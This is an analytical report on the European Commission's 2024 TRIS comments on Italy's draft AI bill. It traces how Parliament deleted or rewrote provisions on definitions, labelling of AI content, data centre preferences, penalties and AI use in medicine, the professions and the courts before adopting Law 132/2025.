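# The European Commission's 2024 comments on Italy's draft AI law and their effect on the law Italy adopted

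## What did Italy notify, and what force did the Commission's answer have?

Law 132 of 23 September 2025 is Italy's general statute on artificial intelligence. According to the law firm Cleary Gottlieb's memorandum *Italy Adopts the First National AI Law in Europe* (2025), Italy was the first EU member state to introduce a dedicated and comprehensive national AI law. Before Parliament could pass the bill, the government had to submit it to the European Commission, the EU's executive, which checks certain draft national rules for obstacles to trade between member states. The Commission answered in November 2024 in document C(2024) 7814, asking Italy to align the bill with the AI Act, the EU's own law on artificial intelligence, and to ensure that the Italian authorities in charge of AI were independent. The force of that answer varied between articles of the bill.

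### The bill and the AI Act

The Italian cabinet adopted the bill on 23 April 2024, according to Digital Policy Alert's legislative tracker entry, *Drafted Bill on Provisions and delegation to the Government on artificial intelligence*. It reached the Senate on 20 May as bill 1146. Its stated aim was to promote a correct, transparent and responsible use of AI with human beings at the centre. Some of its 26 articles set out definitions and general principles, while others covered AI in hospitals, workplaces, the professions, public offices and courts. The bill also named two government agencies as national AI authorities, required labels on AI-generated content, amended copyright and criminal law, and empowered the government to write further rules by decree.

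The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, entered into force on 1 August 2024, while the bill was before the Senate. *Entrata in vigore della legge europea sull'intelligenza artificiale* (2024), the European Commission's press release of that day, lists a harmonised internal market for AI among the Act's goals. The Act sorts AI systems by risk. It bans a few practices, puts its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems, requires transparency from some others, such as chatbots and generators of synthetic images, and leaves most of the rest alone.

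In the government's view, the bill did not overlap with the Act but accompanied it in the areas that belong to domestic law. A Senate committee repeated this position in July 2024, and it appears in the Senate's file on the bill, the Senato della Repubblica's *Disposizioni e delega al Governo in materia di intelligenza artificiale* (2025). But the prime minister's own office had pointed out in a May 2024 briefing, the Dipartimento per il programma di Governo's *Analisi del quadro normativo in materia di Intelligenza artificiale* (2024), that divergent national rules on AI could have fragmented the internal market.

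### Why a member state cannot simply legislate alongside a regulation

An EU directive sets a goal, and each state passes its own law to reach it. Under Article 288 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union (TFEU), a regulation instead binds everyone in every member state without any national law. Lawyers call this direct applicability. In *Variola* (1973) and *Amsterdam Bulb* (1977), the EU Court of Justice ruled that states may not copy a regulation into national law, because the copy hides from citizens that the rule comes from the EU. People may then read it as an ordinary national rule, which the national parliament could change and national courts could interpret on their own.

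States may still pass measures that put a regulation into practice. In the commentary *Dopo il Senato, anche la Camera approva, con ulteriori modifiche*, Agrati (2025), an EU-law researcher at the University of Milan, gives three conditions drawn from this line of cases. The national measure must not hinder the regulation's direct application, must not disguise its EU origin, and must stay within the discretion the regulation leaves to the state. Agrati worried that administrative officials would be the first to apply the Italian bill. They cannot put questions to the Court of Justice, and would probably follow the more familiar Italian text even where it departed from the EU one.

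Whether Italy could add stricter rules of its own depends on how completely the AI Act harmonises the field. Minimum harmonisation lets a state go further than EU law, while full (or maximum) harmonisation makes it unlawful to add national requirements on top of the EU ones, a practice known as "gold-plating". *AI Legislation*, the law firm Hogan Lovells' analysis of the Commission's answer, treats the Act as full harmonisation. Burelli, another EU-law scholar at Milan, is less sure in *Ancora sul “ddl intelligenza artificiale”* (2025). Burelli writes that the choice of a regulation points towards full harmonisation, but that many of the Act's provisions are loosely worded and leave the states room to act, so the Act fits neither category neatly. Burelli also cites a fellow scholar, Marco Inglese, in whose view the EU legislature wanted to move beyond the distinction.

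The Act's text supports the stricter reading for national rules that restrict the development, marketing or use of AI systems. According to its first recital, the Act prevents member states from imposing such restrictions unless it explicitly authorises them. States may, for example, keep or adopt rules on employers' use of AI that protect workers better. They may also choose their own supervisory authorities, within limits. But an extra national labelling duty for AI content conflicts with a duty already in the Act. A general answer about the level of harmonisation would therefore do little to settle whether a particular national rule is allowed.

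The hard cases in between concern matters on which the Act has no detailed rules, such as how a doctor or a judge should work with AI. One could argue that a regulation does not prevent national law on matters outside its scope, as Advocate General Maciej Szpunar, an adviser to the Court of Justice, had reasoned in a case about Airbnb. Burelli rejects that argument here because the Act is "horizontal", meaning that it covers AI systems in every sector except those it expressly excludes, such as defence and national security. If that is right, the Italian rules for particular sectors fell within the Act's field from the start.

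Parliament later tried to answer the gold-plating charge with a clause in Article 3(5), under which the law creates no new obligations beyond those of the AI Act. The clause appears in the version that the Senate sent to the lower house in March 2025, which the Camera dei deputati's *Disposizioni e deleghe al Governo in materia di intelligenza artificiale* (2025) accompanies. Such a clause helps a court choose between two readings of an unclear provision, but it has little effect on a provision that plainly imposes an extra obligation.

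### How the TRIS procedure works

To catch trade barriers early, Directive (EU) 2015/1535 requires member states to send certain draft rules to the Commission before adopting them. This is usually called the TRIS procedure, after the Technical Regulation Information System, the database in which the Commission logs each case.

Only "technical regulations" fall under the duty. The term covers binding product requirements and also general rules aimed specifically at online services, such as a labelling duty for video platforms. It does not cover every law that happens to affect a technology company. In the Italian bill, according to Agrati, three provisions qualified:

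- Article 5(1)(d), which steered public buyers towards AI suppliers that keep "critical" data in data centres on Italian soil;
- Article 23(1)(b), which required a visible or audible mark on AI-generated content;
- Article 23(1)(c), which put related duties on video-sharing platforms.

A state must wait three months after the Commission receives its draft before adopting it. During this standstill, the Commission and the other member states can send comments, which the state must take into account "as far as possible" in its further work on the draft. They can also deliver a detailed opinion, a formal finding that the draft may obstruct free movement within the internal market. A detailed opinion extends the standstill from three months to four for rules on online services and to six for most other technical rules. The state must also report what it intends to do in response. For rules on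 services, it must explain why if it does not follow the opinion.

Whichever response the Commission gives, the TRIS procedure allows a state to adopt the text it wants once the standstill ends. The state must then send the Commission the final version. If that version breaches EU law, the Commission can open infringement proceedings under Article 258 TFEU, which start with a letter of formal notice, followed by a reasoned opinion and then an action before the Court of Justice. The Commission must start with the letter even if it has already delivered a detailed opinion, because a draft law does not infringe EU law.

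States face a stronger sanction for skipping the procedure than for disregarding a detailed opinion. In *CIA Security* (1996) the Court held that national courts must refuse to apply a technical rule that the state never notified, and in *Unilever Italia* (2000) it extended this to a rule adopted during the standstill. A company facing such a rule can rely on the breach of procedure alone. If the state disregards a detailed opinion, courts do not automatically have to set the rule aside. The company would have to show that the substance of the rule conflicts with EU law, in this case the AI Act or the treaty rules on free movement.

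### Which document, and which date?

Agrati dates the notification to 2 August 2024, one day after the AI Act entered into force. Sources give two reference numbers for it, 2024/0438/IT and 2024/0212/I. Burelli gives the first, and the TRIS database supports it, since its numbers run in order of receipt. The European Commission's *Communication de la Commission* (2024) acknowledges notification 2024/0405/IT, received on 17 July, and its *Comunicação da Comissão* (2024) acknowledges 2024/0434/IT, received on 1 August. The number 0438 is therefore consistent with 2 August, while 0212 would have been assigned months earlier.

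Burelli and Agrati date the Commission's answer to 4 November 2024, but the Senate and Hogan Lovells date it to 5 November. The same records show that the standstill for the draft received on 1 August ended on Monday 4 November, after a long weekend. By the same calculation, a draft received on 2 August had the same deadline. Most likely, the Commission issued its answer on 4 November, the last day allowed, and 5 November is the date when it sent the answer to Italy or when Italy registered it.

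A more important disagreement is over how much of the bill the detailed opinion covered. Burelli, relying on an annex to the record of the Chamber of Deputies' sitting of 11 November 2024, reports a detailed opinion on Articles 5(1)(d) and 23 only, and explains that the definitions in Article 2 drew no formal objection because they are not a technical rule. Hogan Lovells describes a detailed opinion that criticised virtually every key point of the bill. The Senate's EU Policies Committee gives the fullest account, with a summary in the Senato della Repubblica file that lists ten points on nine articles. Like Hogan Lovells, the committee calls the whole document a detailed opinion (*parere circostanziato*).

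Both accounts can be true if one document contained both a detailed opinion on the notified technical rules and comments on everything else. The Commission combines the two in other cases, and the directive gives it no power to issue a detailed opinion on, for example, the independence of a supervisory authority. This reading remains an inference because no full public text of C(2024) 7814 has been found, but it is the only one that accounts for all the records. If it is right, the ten points divide as follows.

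| Article of the bill | Subject | Probable status |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Missing reference to the AI Act | Comment |
| 2 | Definitions | Comment |
| 5(1)(d) | Preference for data centres in Italy | Detailed opinion |
| 7(3) | Information for patients | Comment |
| 12 | AI in the professions | Comment |
| 14 | AI in the courts | Comment |
| 18 and 22 | Independence of the AI authorities | Comment |
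| 22(3) | Future rules on unlawful uses of AI | Comment |
| 23(1)(b) | Marks on AI-generated content | Detailed opinion |
| 23(1)(c) | Duties of video-sharing platforms | Detailed opinion |

Italy therefore had to consider the Commission's comments on most of the bill seriously, but did not have to reply formally. If the Commission was right that a provision conflicts with the AI Act, however, the Act prevails over that provision, regardless of how the objection was labelled in 2024.

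### How the answer reached Parliament

The Chamber of Deputies knew of the Commission's opinion by 11 November. The Senate, which had the bill before it, took longer to react. On 20 November its EU Policies Committee, led by Giulio Terzi di Sant'Agata of the governing party Fratelli d'Italia, adopted an opinion that found no problem with the bill under EU law but advised the Senate to align the bill's definitions with the Act. The minutes, in the Senato della Repubblica's *Resoconto sommario n. 358* (2024), do not mention the Commission's opinion. One opposition senator, Marco Lombardo, reminded colleagues that national law must not replicate EU provisions that already apply directly.

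A week later the same committee reviewed the pending amendments. This time it set out the Commission's objections point by point and cited *Variola* and *Amsterdam Bulb*. It did not object to the amendments, "on the assumption" that the Senate would respect the detailed opinion. Hogan Lovells attributes a very similar statement to members of the government, but the text appears to be the committee's.

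The government's intentions are harder to document. Alessio Butti, the under-secretary responsible for digital innovation, attended the lead committees' sittings of 20 and 27 November, but the minutes in the Senato della Repubblica's *Commissioni 8ª e 10ª riunite* (2024) record no statement from him about the Commission's answer. The committees next took up the bill on 11 March 2025, when the two rapporteurs, both from the governing majority, tabled thirteen amendments, including changes to Articles 1, 2, 7, 12, 14, 18 and 22. The Commission had criticised all seven of these articles. The Senate also changed the other two articles the Commission had criticised, Articles 5 and 23.

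The standstill can explain only part of that winter pause. It ran until about 2 December for rules on online services, and until early February 2025 at the latest if the six-month period applied to any of the three provisions. The committees were also waiting for other things, including the Budget Committee's opinion on dozens of amendments, which came at the start of the March sitting.

Parliament held all its votes on the bill after the standstill had ended, so nobody can challenge Law 132 on the ground that Parliament acted too early. The Senate passed the amended bill on 20 March 2025, and the Chamber of Deputies followed on 25 June. *DDL sull'intelligenza artificiale* (2025), a briefing by the Partito Democratico, the main opposition party, which voted against the bill, gives the Chamber's count as 136 to 94 with 5 abstentions. Because the Chamber had made further changes, the bill went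 back to the Senate, which gave its final approval on 17 September. The law entered into force on 10 October 2025.

### Did Italy reply, and did the Commission pursue the matter?

Italy had to report to the Commission at least on Articles 5(1)(d) and 23, but it is not publicly established whether it did. Such exchanges are easy to trace in other cases. For a draft that Italy notified in October 2024, the Commission logged a detailed opinion on 15 January 2025, an Italian answer on 24 February and the adopted text in October. In an earlier reply, sent in 2024 and concerning rules on investment in audiovisual works, the Italian government argued that it had largely followed the Commission's detailed opinion and therefore did not need to notify the revised draft again. It could have argued much the same about the AI bill after March 2025, when the Senate deleted Article 23 and softened Article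 5(1)(d).

According to Agrati, the Commission had warned that it might open infringement proceedings if the final text disregarded its objections. Burelli expected Parliament to accept the Commission's objections to the two articles covered by the detailed opinion. The outcome for the rules on health care and the courts seemed to Burelli much harder to predict, because the Commission had not formally contested them and they mattered more politically. In July 2025, after most of the changes had been made, Agrati still considered the risk of proceedings real. No proceedings over Law 132 had become publicly known by December 2026.

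The European Parliament and Council's *Regolamento (UE) 2026/1744* (2026) has since amended the AI Act. The Commission's proposal for that regulation would have given existing systems more time to meet the marking duty in Article 50(2) and eased the penalty rules in Article 99 for mid-sized firms. It would not have changed the substance of the provisions the Commission had relied on against Italy.

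## Which provisions did Parliament delete or rewrite to match EU law?

Parliament deleted the labelling rule, replaced two definitions with references to the AI Act and softened the preference for Italian data centres. It kept the government's power to write new rules on unlawful uses of AI. The Commission's influence is clearest on labelling, because some amendments pending in the Senate when its comments arrived would have required stricter labels. Its influence on the definitions is harder to isolate, because a Senate committee had asked for the main correction a month before Italy notified the bill.

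The amendments to the bill came from individual senators and from the two rapporteurs, Rosa and Minasi. The individual senators had filed theirs by 12 November 2024 at the latest, since the minutes of 20 November show the committees going through amendments already published with the record of an earlier sitting (Senato della Repubblica, 2024). They had at most eight days to react to the Commission and probably wrote most of their amendments before learning of its comments. The rapporteurs filed a package in March 2025 and added four more amendments a day later (Il Diario del Lavoro, 2025).

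The Budget Committee's lists in the Senato della Repubblica file on the bill include no rapporteurs' amendments to Articles 3, 5 or 23. The two articles under the detailed opinion therefore seem to have changed through senators' own amendments. Some of these had reached a second version by March, perhaps at the request of the rapporteurs or the government. AssoSoftware's *Bozza Em.ti Relatori Ddl IA AS 1146* (2025) contains a draft of the rapporteurs' package with explanatory notes. In the note on patient information, the rapporteurs base their argument on the EU's data protection rules, which they say already apply to health care.

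### Definitions

Article 2 of the original bill, published by the technology news site Key4biz, defined three terms. The government copied the definition of "AI system" word for word from the AI Act and took the wording for "data" from another EU regulation, the Data Governance Act. It defined "AI models" as models that identify recurring structures in collections of data, can perform a wide range of distinct tasks and can be built into a variety of systems or applications.

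The AI Act does not define "AI model", only "general-purpose AI models", which must show significant generality. That definition, in Article 3(63), excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. An unreleased prototype in a university laboratory could therefore have been an "AI model" under the bill but not a general-purpose AI model under the Act. The Commission objected to this difference and said Italy should refer to the Act's definitions rather than copy them.

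The Senate aligned two of the three definitions with the EU AI Act. *Legge 23 settembre 2025, n. 132* (2025) uses the Act's definitions of an AI system, in Article 3(1), and of AI models, in Article 3(63). The definition of "data" did not change. A new second paragraph refers to the Act's definitions "for what is not expressly provided".

This brought the law into line with the Act but made it less internally consistent. Burelli (2026), in *Principi e finalità della legge italiana*, points out that "AI models" in the Italian law must now mean general-purpose models only, although Article 1 still refers to AI models without qualification. Articles 1 and 3 also set principles for research on AI models, but the definition borrowed from the Act excludes models used only for research before release.

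Agrati has a different worry, that an official could read the words "for what is not expressly provided" to mean that Italian law comes first and the AI Act merely fills the gaps. Agrati would have preferred to delete Article 2. Burelli had suggested the same before the Senate voted, arguing that even a plain reference to the Act is superfluous and could hide the EU origin of the rule. Both scholars are criticising the remedy that the Commission had proposed.

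The danger seems small because the new paragraph concerns definitions, not the Act's duties, and Article 1(2) requires the whole law to be interpreted in conformity with the Act. Italy still defines only "data" in its own text, and there the copying problem concerns the Data Governance Act. The Chamber of Deputies did not change the definitions article. When its committees debated a further amendment to the definition of "AI system" on 28 May 2025, one deputy cited the Act's direct applicability and complained that the rapporteurs and the government did not want to change the text (Camera dei deputati, 2025).

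The Commission probably had some influence on how Parliament corrected the definitions, but the Senate had already recognised the need for a correction. On 2 July 2024, before the Commission's answer, the Senate's Constitutional Affairs Committee recommended aligning "AI models" with Article 3(63). It did not question the definition of "AI system", which was already identical to the Act's. Replacing that definition with a reference to the Act changed nothing of substance and makes sense mainly as a response to the Commission's objection to copying. About two weeks after the Commission's answer, the Senate's EU Policies Committee also suggested a direct reference as an alternative to aligning the wording.

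### Two clauses about the AI Act itself

Article 1(2) of the bill required the law to be interpreted in conformity with EU law. The Commission wanted a specific reference to the AI Act, and the Senate replaced the general reference to EU law with a reference to the Act. According to Burelli's later commentary, this reference is dynamic, so changes to the Act automatically affect how the Italian law must be read. The new wording is narrower because it no longer covers other EU rules, such as those on data protection, although those rules still bind Italy.

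The origin of the clause in Article 3(5) against new obligations is less certain. It was not in the government's bill, and the Commission's ten points, as the Senate summarised them, did not ask for it. The Senate added it, limiting it to obligations "for AI systems and for general-purpose AI models". Anitec-Assinform, an association of Italian digital technology companies, told the Chamber that it had urged Parliament not to add obligations to those in the AI Act, and welcomed the clause as reflecting that principle. Industry lobbying is therefore at least as plausible a cause as the Commission's answer, although the two pushed in the same direction.

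The clause does not describe the law quite accurately. For example, Article 4(4) requires a parent's consent before a child under 14 may use AI technologies, and the AI Act has no such rule.

### Labels on AI-generated content

Article 23 of the bill would have amended Italy's code on audiovisual media. It covered AI-generated or AI-altered informational content that presented false facts as real on television, radio and streaming services. It would have required the author or the holder of the commercial rights to add a visible sign with the letters "IA", the Italian abbreviation for AI, or an audible equivalent. This label had to appear at the beginning, at the end and after every advertising break. Video-sharing platforms under Italian jurisdiction would also have had to protect the public from such content and let uploaders declare that they had used AI. AGCOM, the communications regulator,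 would have imposed the penalties.

Article 50 of the AI Act divides transparency duties differently, between the "provider" that develops an AI system and the "deployer" that uses it. Suppose a production company uses an AI tool to add floodwater to real footage of a dry street for a news report. An Italian channel streams the report with two advertising breaks, and a viewer then uploads it to a video platform.

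| Who | Bill, Article 23 | AI Act, Article 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Developer of the AI tool | No duty | Must ensure that the output carries a machine-readable mark and is detectable as AI-made |
| Production company | "IA" sign at the start, after both breaks and at the end | Clear disclosure by the time viewers first see the scene; no set wording and no repetition |
| Video platform | A function for uploaders to declare AI content, and measures to protect the public | No duty merely for hosting the video |

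The production company would have had to comply with both the AI Act and Italy's draft law. A single caption under the flooded street could meet the AI Act's requirement, but the draft law would still have required the Italian sign in four places.

The bill's labelling rule was stricter than the AI Act's in some respects but not all. It fully exempted plainly satirical, artistic or fictional works from carrying the sign, whereas the AI Act still requires a discreet disclosure for deepfakes in such works. Read literally, the bill also covered only content altered with the rights holders' consent, so someone who manipulated footage without permission would not have had to label it. Burelli describes the rule as applying to any content made or changed with AI, which overstates its scope.

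The Commission considered that the sign overlapped with Article 50(2) and (4) of the AI Act and went beyond them. It also found it unclear how the platform rule avoided overlapping with Article 50. Burelli points out that trimming the Italian duties to match the Act would not have solved the problem, because EU law bars member states from copying a regulation into national law. The Senate removed the entire article from the bill, which Agrati considers its most significant change.

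The evidence that the Commission caused the deletion is circumstantial but fairly strong. Before the Senate took account of the Commission's answer, the Constitutional Affairs, Justice and EU Policies committees had all given opinions on the bill without recommending any change to Article 23. The government had defended the article to the Budget Committee in July 2024, saying that AGCOM could handle the new tasks with its existing staff. Hogan Lovells found that one amendment pending in November would have tightened the rules further by requiring identifiable markers on AI-generated content and tracking of the sources used in training. Four months later the Senate dropped the article. Amendment 23.1 was in its second version by 11 March, but neither its text nor a statement of reasons is available to confirm that the Commission's answer led to the deletion.

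By deleting the Italian sign, Parliament gave up a requirement that, unless delayed, would have applied about ten months before the European duties. Law 132 took effect in October 2025, while Article 50 was to apply only from 2 August 2026 under the AI Act's original timetable. Parliament did keep the bill's separate criminal offence of harming someone by spreading deceptive AI-made images, video or voices without their consent. The chapter that had contained Article 23 kept its title, on the protection of users and copyright, although only the copyright article was left in it.

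### Data centres in Italy

Article 5(1)(d) concerns the online platforms through which public bodies buy goods and services. The bill required the state to steer these platforms to favour AI suppliers whose solutions keep and process "critical" data in data centres in Italy. A French cloud company with servers in Lyon would have been at a disadvantage against a competitor with servers in Milan, even if its service were equally secure.

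EU law protects the freedom to provide services across borders. A 2018 regulation also bans requirements to keep non-personal data in a particular member state. The ban covers requirements that arise through public procurement and allows exceptions only where public security justifies them. These rules help to explain why the Commission asked Italy to clarify "critical" data and limit the term to cases where national security is at stake.

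Accounts of the objection differ slightly. Agrati says the Commission made two criticisms, that "critical" was vague and that the provision favoured Italian data centres, and cites Burelli for both. But Burelli presents the second mainly as an analysis of the provision, and the Senate's summary mentions only the request about critical data. The Commission may therefore have accepted a national preference in principle, if it served national security.

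Under the final text, preference "may" go to solutions that keep "strategic" data in Italy. The law does not define "strategic". Italy's cybersecurity agency, ACN, classifies public data as strategic, critical or ordinary, and uses "strategic" only for data whose compromise could harm national security. If courts read Article 5 the same way, adding the word meets the Commission's request.

Agrati still sees a barely veiled national preference. The word "may" makes it clear that public bodies need not exclude foreign data centres, but the law still allows, and perhaps suggests, unequal treatment that Agrati finds unjustified. In the law's defence, the provision ends by requiring respect for competition law, non-discrimination and proportionality, but those words were already in the original bill and the Commission still objected. In practice, "may" shifts the legal risk to individual tenders,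 where a public buyer that favours an Italian site would have to justify its choice.

The Senate also made one part of the provision stricter by requiring backup and recovery arrangements to be located in Italy as well, a change Agrati does not discuss. A supplier with its main servers in Milan and a backup site in Frankfurt could have qualified for the preference under the bill, but does not under the law.

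Senators had simpler remedies. Amendments 5.15 to 5.17 would have added "or of a member state of the European Union" after "national territory", which, as Burelli notes, would have removed the discrimination between member states. The EU Policies Committee suggested rewarding suppliers with data centres in Italy or, failing that, in NATO countries, a criterion that would have admitted the United States but not Ireland or Austria. The final text contains neither. The Senate thus followed the Commission on the type of data but kept the geographical preference. The Camera dei deputati dossier records the new wording without giving a reason for it, and its summary of the article still uses the word "critical" for the data.

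### A stricter server rule that did not survive

While softening Article 5, the Senate added a much stricter rule to Article 6. It required AI systems intended for use in the public sphere to run on servers in Italy, except those used in military operations abroad. The stated purpose was to protect sovereignty and citizens' sensitive data. The rule was an obligation rather than a preference and covered all data, and the Senate adopted it four months after the Commission had objected to the milder provision. Italy had not included the rule in the draft it notified, and the TRIS directive requires a new notification when a state makes a draft significantly more restrictive. Keeping the rule could therefore have exposed it to challenge in the national courts.

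The Chamber's committees removed the rule in June 2025. Their dossier raises several doubts about it. The meaning of "public sphere" was unclear. The EU Services Directive restricts national requirements on the equipment that service providers use, and data protection law restricts barriers to moving personal data within the Union, though both allow exceptions for reasons such as public security. The rule was also hard to reconcile with the voluntary preference in Article 5 and with the new commitment in Article 3 to add no obligations beyond those in the AI Act.

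These arguments come from EU law, but the dossier's discussion of the rule does not mention the Commission's answer. The deletion is therefore better evidence that the Chamber's own legal scrutiny had an effect than that the Commission's objection did. Some senators regretted the deletion, and at the third reading Basso and seven colleagues tabled a non-binding motion that recalled the deleted rule (Senato della Repubblica has the text).

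### Unlawful uses and penalties

In Article 22(3) of the bill, Parliament empowered the government to issue decrees that would "organically" define the rules on using AI for unlawful purposes. In Italy such a delegation must include criteria for the government to follow. The bill's criteria called for ways to block and remove unlawful AI-generated content, longer sentences where AI made an intentional crime seriously worse, and new offences for people who intentionally or negligently failed to take security measures when producing, distributing or professionally using AI systems.

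The Commission reminded Italy that Article 99 of the AI Act already covers penalties for operators that breach the Act. Member states set the detailed rules within the common limits in that article. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover for banned practices, and €15 million or 3% for most other breaches, whichever is higher in each case. For smaller firms, the maximum is the lower of the two figures.

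How far the new Italian offence overlaps with the AI Act depends on the conduct. The Act requires high-risk systems to be secure against cyberattacks, so a company that neglected this could be fined under the Act and prosecuted under Italian law for the same failure. A fraudster who clones someone's voice is in a different position, because the Act contains no criminal law on fraud. Burelli considered the delegation perhaps superfluous and expected Parliament to drop the wording about organically defining the rules. But that part of the Commission's concern was limited from the start, because Article 99 leaves states some choice of penalties and does not expressly rule out criminal ones.

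Parliament kept the delegation as Article 24(3) to (5). In June 2025 the Chamber's dossier still described it as a power for the "organic definition" of the rules on unlawful uses. The rapporteurs proposed several changes to Article 22, and one of them, amendment 22.100, fits Article 99 of the AI Act well. It allowed the government to depart from the usual limits on penalties in decrees that implement EU law. Those limits cap administrative fines at €150,000, far below what the AI Act requires. But the amendment applied to the separate power to adapt Italian law to the Act and left the power over unlawful uses in place.

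The recorded discussion of that second power was about domestic law. In November 2024 the Justice Committee wanted to remove the power from the bill and examine it separately, because the committee considered the subject important enough for its own law. In March 2025 the same committee warned that the penalty clause in amendment 22.100 might be too vague, since the Italian Constitutional Court requires Parliament to give the government precise criteria for criminal penalties. Neither opinion mentions Article 99, and of the four provisions, this one shows the least evidence that the Commission's objection had an effect.

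The EU Policies Committee had also advised cutting the government's deadline for adapting Italian law from twelve months to three, because the AI Act's chapter on penalties was to apply from 2 August 2025. Parliament did not finish the law until September 2025, and the government sent its draft decree to the Senate only on 3 July 2026. The cover page of that draft, Senato della Repubblica's *Schema di decreto legislativo recante adeguamento della normativa nazionale* (2026), cites paragraphs 1 and 2 of Article 24 as its basis. The decree therefore uses the power to adapt Italian law to the AI Act, not the power over unlawful uses to which the Commission had objected.

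## Did the limits on AI in medicine, the professions and the courts survive?

The Senate reduced the information that patients must be given to what the Commission had asked for, and it dropped the closed list of AI uses allowed in the courts. The limit on lawyers, accountants and other professionals survived with slightly softer wording. The Senate's Justice Committee had sought the opposite changes to the Commission's on professionals and judges.

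### Graded duties and blanket limits

The AI Act sets duties according to a system's purpose. According to the Camera dei deputati dossier, before selling a high-risk system, a provider must show that the system meets requirements on data quality, documentation, human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity. The system is then legal to sell and use. Below that level, only the general transparency duties apply. Agrati observes that the Italian bill, by contrast, limited AI systems in the professions and the courts whether or not they were high-risk.

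Hogan Lovells gives the closest account of what the Commission requested, probably in comments rather than in the detailed opinion.

| Rule | The bill | The Commission's request | Law 132/2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients: Article 7(3) | Right to know that AI is in use, its diagnostic and therapeutic benefits, and its decision logic | Limit the information to the use of AI | Right to know that AI is in use |
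| Professionals: Article 12, now 13 | AI "permitted for" support tasks only | Remove the restrictions on systems that are not high-risk | AI "aimed at" support tasks only |
| Judges: Article 14, now 15 | AI only for organising and simplifying judicial work and for legal research | Follow the AI Act and allow AI that does not harm fundamental rights | No closed list; only the judge decides on law, facts, evidence and rulings |

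### Patients

If software analyses a woman's mammogram before a radiologist looks at it, the law requires the hospital to tell her only that it used AI. The bill would also have required the hospital to tell her what diagnostic benefit the technology brings and how the software reaches its conclusions.

Even the shorter rule, in Article 7(3), goes further than the AI Act, which requires users of certain high-risk systems to inform the people affected. The Italian rule covers any AI technology in health care, apparently including programs that schedule appointments. The Commission seems to have accepted this broader scope, so it did not apply its risk-based reasoning strictly to patients.

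The rapporteurs supported the change with a data protection argument similar to one Burelli had made a month earlier. Burelli argued that the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) already ensures enough transparency when automated processing leads to sensitive health decisions, and that a parallel Italian duty would obscure the EU rule. But the Senate shortened the paragraph exactly as the Commission had suggested, so the Commission probably had some influence.

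The data protection argument leaves a gap, because the GDPR's right to learn the logic behind a decision mainly covers decisions made without meaningful human involvement. Article 7(5) of the Italian law leaves every medical decision to doctors, so that right will seldom help a patient. Article 86 of the AI Act gives people harmed by certain decisions based on AI output a right to an explanation, but only if the system is listed in Annex III. Emergency triage is listed there, but diagnostic software usually counts as high-risk because it is a medical device, and so falls outside Article 86.

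The Camera dei deputati dossier describes AI in health care as high-risk and therefore subject to stricter information duties. This is too broad, because the Act classifies particular uses, not the whole sector. Those duties mostly require the developer to inform the hospital, not the patient. Italy's 2017 law on informed consent allows the woman in the example to ask about the benefits and risks of the examination, but no rule clearly entitles her to learn how the software reached its result.

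### Professionals

Article 12 of the bill covered what Italian law calls the intellectual professions, such as law, accountancy and engineering. It permitted AI only for support tasks and required human intellectual work to prevail. Article 13 of the adopted law, *Legge 23 settembre 2025, n. 132*, replaces "permitted for" with "aimed at" but keeps the word "only" and the requirement that human work prevail.

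A lawyer might have an AI tool draft a long supply contract and then spend an hour correcting it. The AI Act does not stop this. The tool is not high-risk, because the Annex III entry on justice covers systems for courts and alternative dispute resolution, not for lawyers advising clients. Under the Italian bill, a client could have objected that the software did most of the intellectual work and that this was not permitted. Under the adopted law, the client can object that the tool did more than support the lawyer and that human work did not prevail. In both cases, the lawyer would answer that the real intellectual work was choosing the terms and checking the draft.

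The change from "permitted" to "aimed at" is arguably a real one. "Permitted" separates lawful from unlawful use, whereas "aimed at" describes a purpose, so a court could read the new sentence as a principle and not a prohibition. Agrati considers the new version somewhat more permissive. The duty to interpret the whole law in conformity with the AI Act also favours the softer reading. But it is hard to read "only" as a mere description, and Article 13 lacks the exception the Commission had requested for systems that are not high-risk.

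ADVANT Nctm's *Artificial Intelligence Bill* (2025), a law firm's analysis published the day after the Senate's vote, concluded that the Senate did not appear to have considered the objections on health care, the professions and the courts. This is nearly true for the professions. Article 13, which covers them, sets no penalty of its own, so its wording will matter mainly in disputes over fees, negligence and professional discipline.

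The Justice Committee had wanted much stricter rules. It adopted its opinion on 20 November 2024, sixteen days after the Commission's answer, and did not mention that answer (Senato della Repubblica, *Resoconto sommario n. 204 del 20/11/2024*, 2024). The committee suggested that professionals inform clients about AI before starting work, in a document the client signs, and that the contract be void otherwise. Clients could insist on purely human work, and professional bodies would punish breaches of the duty to inform. The committee also proposed banning any AI system not "validated" under the AI Act. Since the Act requires a conformity assessment only for high-risk systems, the ban, taken literally, would have covered the lawyer's drafting tool and most other office software.

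These suggestions had broad support. The committee's chair, Giulia Bongiorno, who had drafted the opinion, said it included points from all the political groups. Alfredo Bazoli of the opposition Partito Democratico proposed making the suggestions formal conditions to give them more weight. Bongiorno replied that this could put too much political pressure on the lead committees over technical points.

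The Senate adopted almost none of the stricter duties that its own committee had proposed. Article 13(2) requires professionals to inform clients about the AI systems they use, in clear, simple and exhaustive language, but it prescribes no signed document and no deadline. The new verb seems to come from the rapporteurs' amendment 12.100, to which the Justice Committee raised no objection in March 2025, according to the Senato della Repubblica file. The restriction that the Commission wanted removed stayed in the law.

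### Judges

Article 14 of the bill allowed AI in judicial work only to organise and simplify that work and to research case law and legal scholarship. Annex III, point 8(a), of the AI Act instead treats systems as high-risk if they help a judicial authority to research and interpret facts and law, or to apply the law to a concrete set of facts. Courts may use such systems if the provider and the court meet the duties for high-risk AI.

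The bill and the AI Act classify court uses of AI differently. A program that compares witness statements and points out contradictions would probably have fallen outside the bill's list, because it deals with evidence, but the Act would allow it as a high-risk system. A search engine for case law was on the bill's list, yet it may also be high-risk under the Act, since it helps judges to research the law. The Commission has drafted guidelines on such classifications. ADVANT Nctm's *The Commission’s New Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems* (2026) describes them as non-binding but the main aid to interpretation.

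Burelli argued that the bill's list breached Article 6 of the Act, which sets the rules for classifying systems as high-risk and, in Burelli's reading, does not allow states to restrict use further. In February 2025 Burelli predicted that Parliament would keep the sector-specific rules but remove explicit restrictions on systems that are not high-risk, which is roughly what happened for the courts.

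Article 15 of the law now opens by reserving to the *magistrato* (a judge or prosecutor) every decision on interpreting and applying the law, assessing facts and evidence, and adopting rulings. A judge may therefore read a program's list of contradictions in testimony but must decide personally which witness to believe. This is close to recital 61 of the AI Act, under which AI may support judges but a human must make the final decision.

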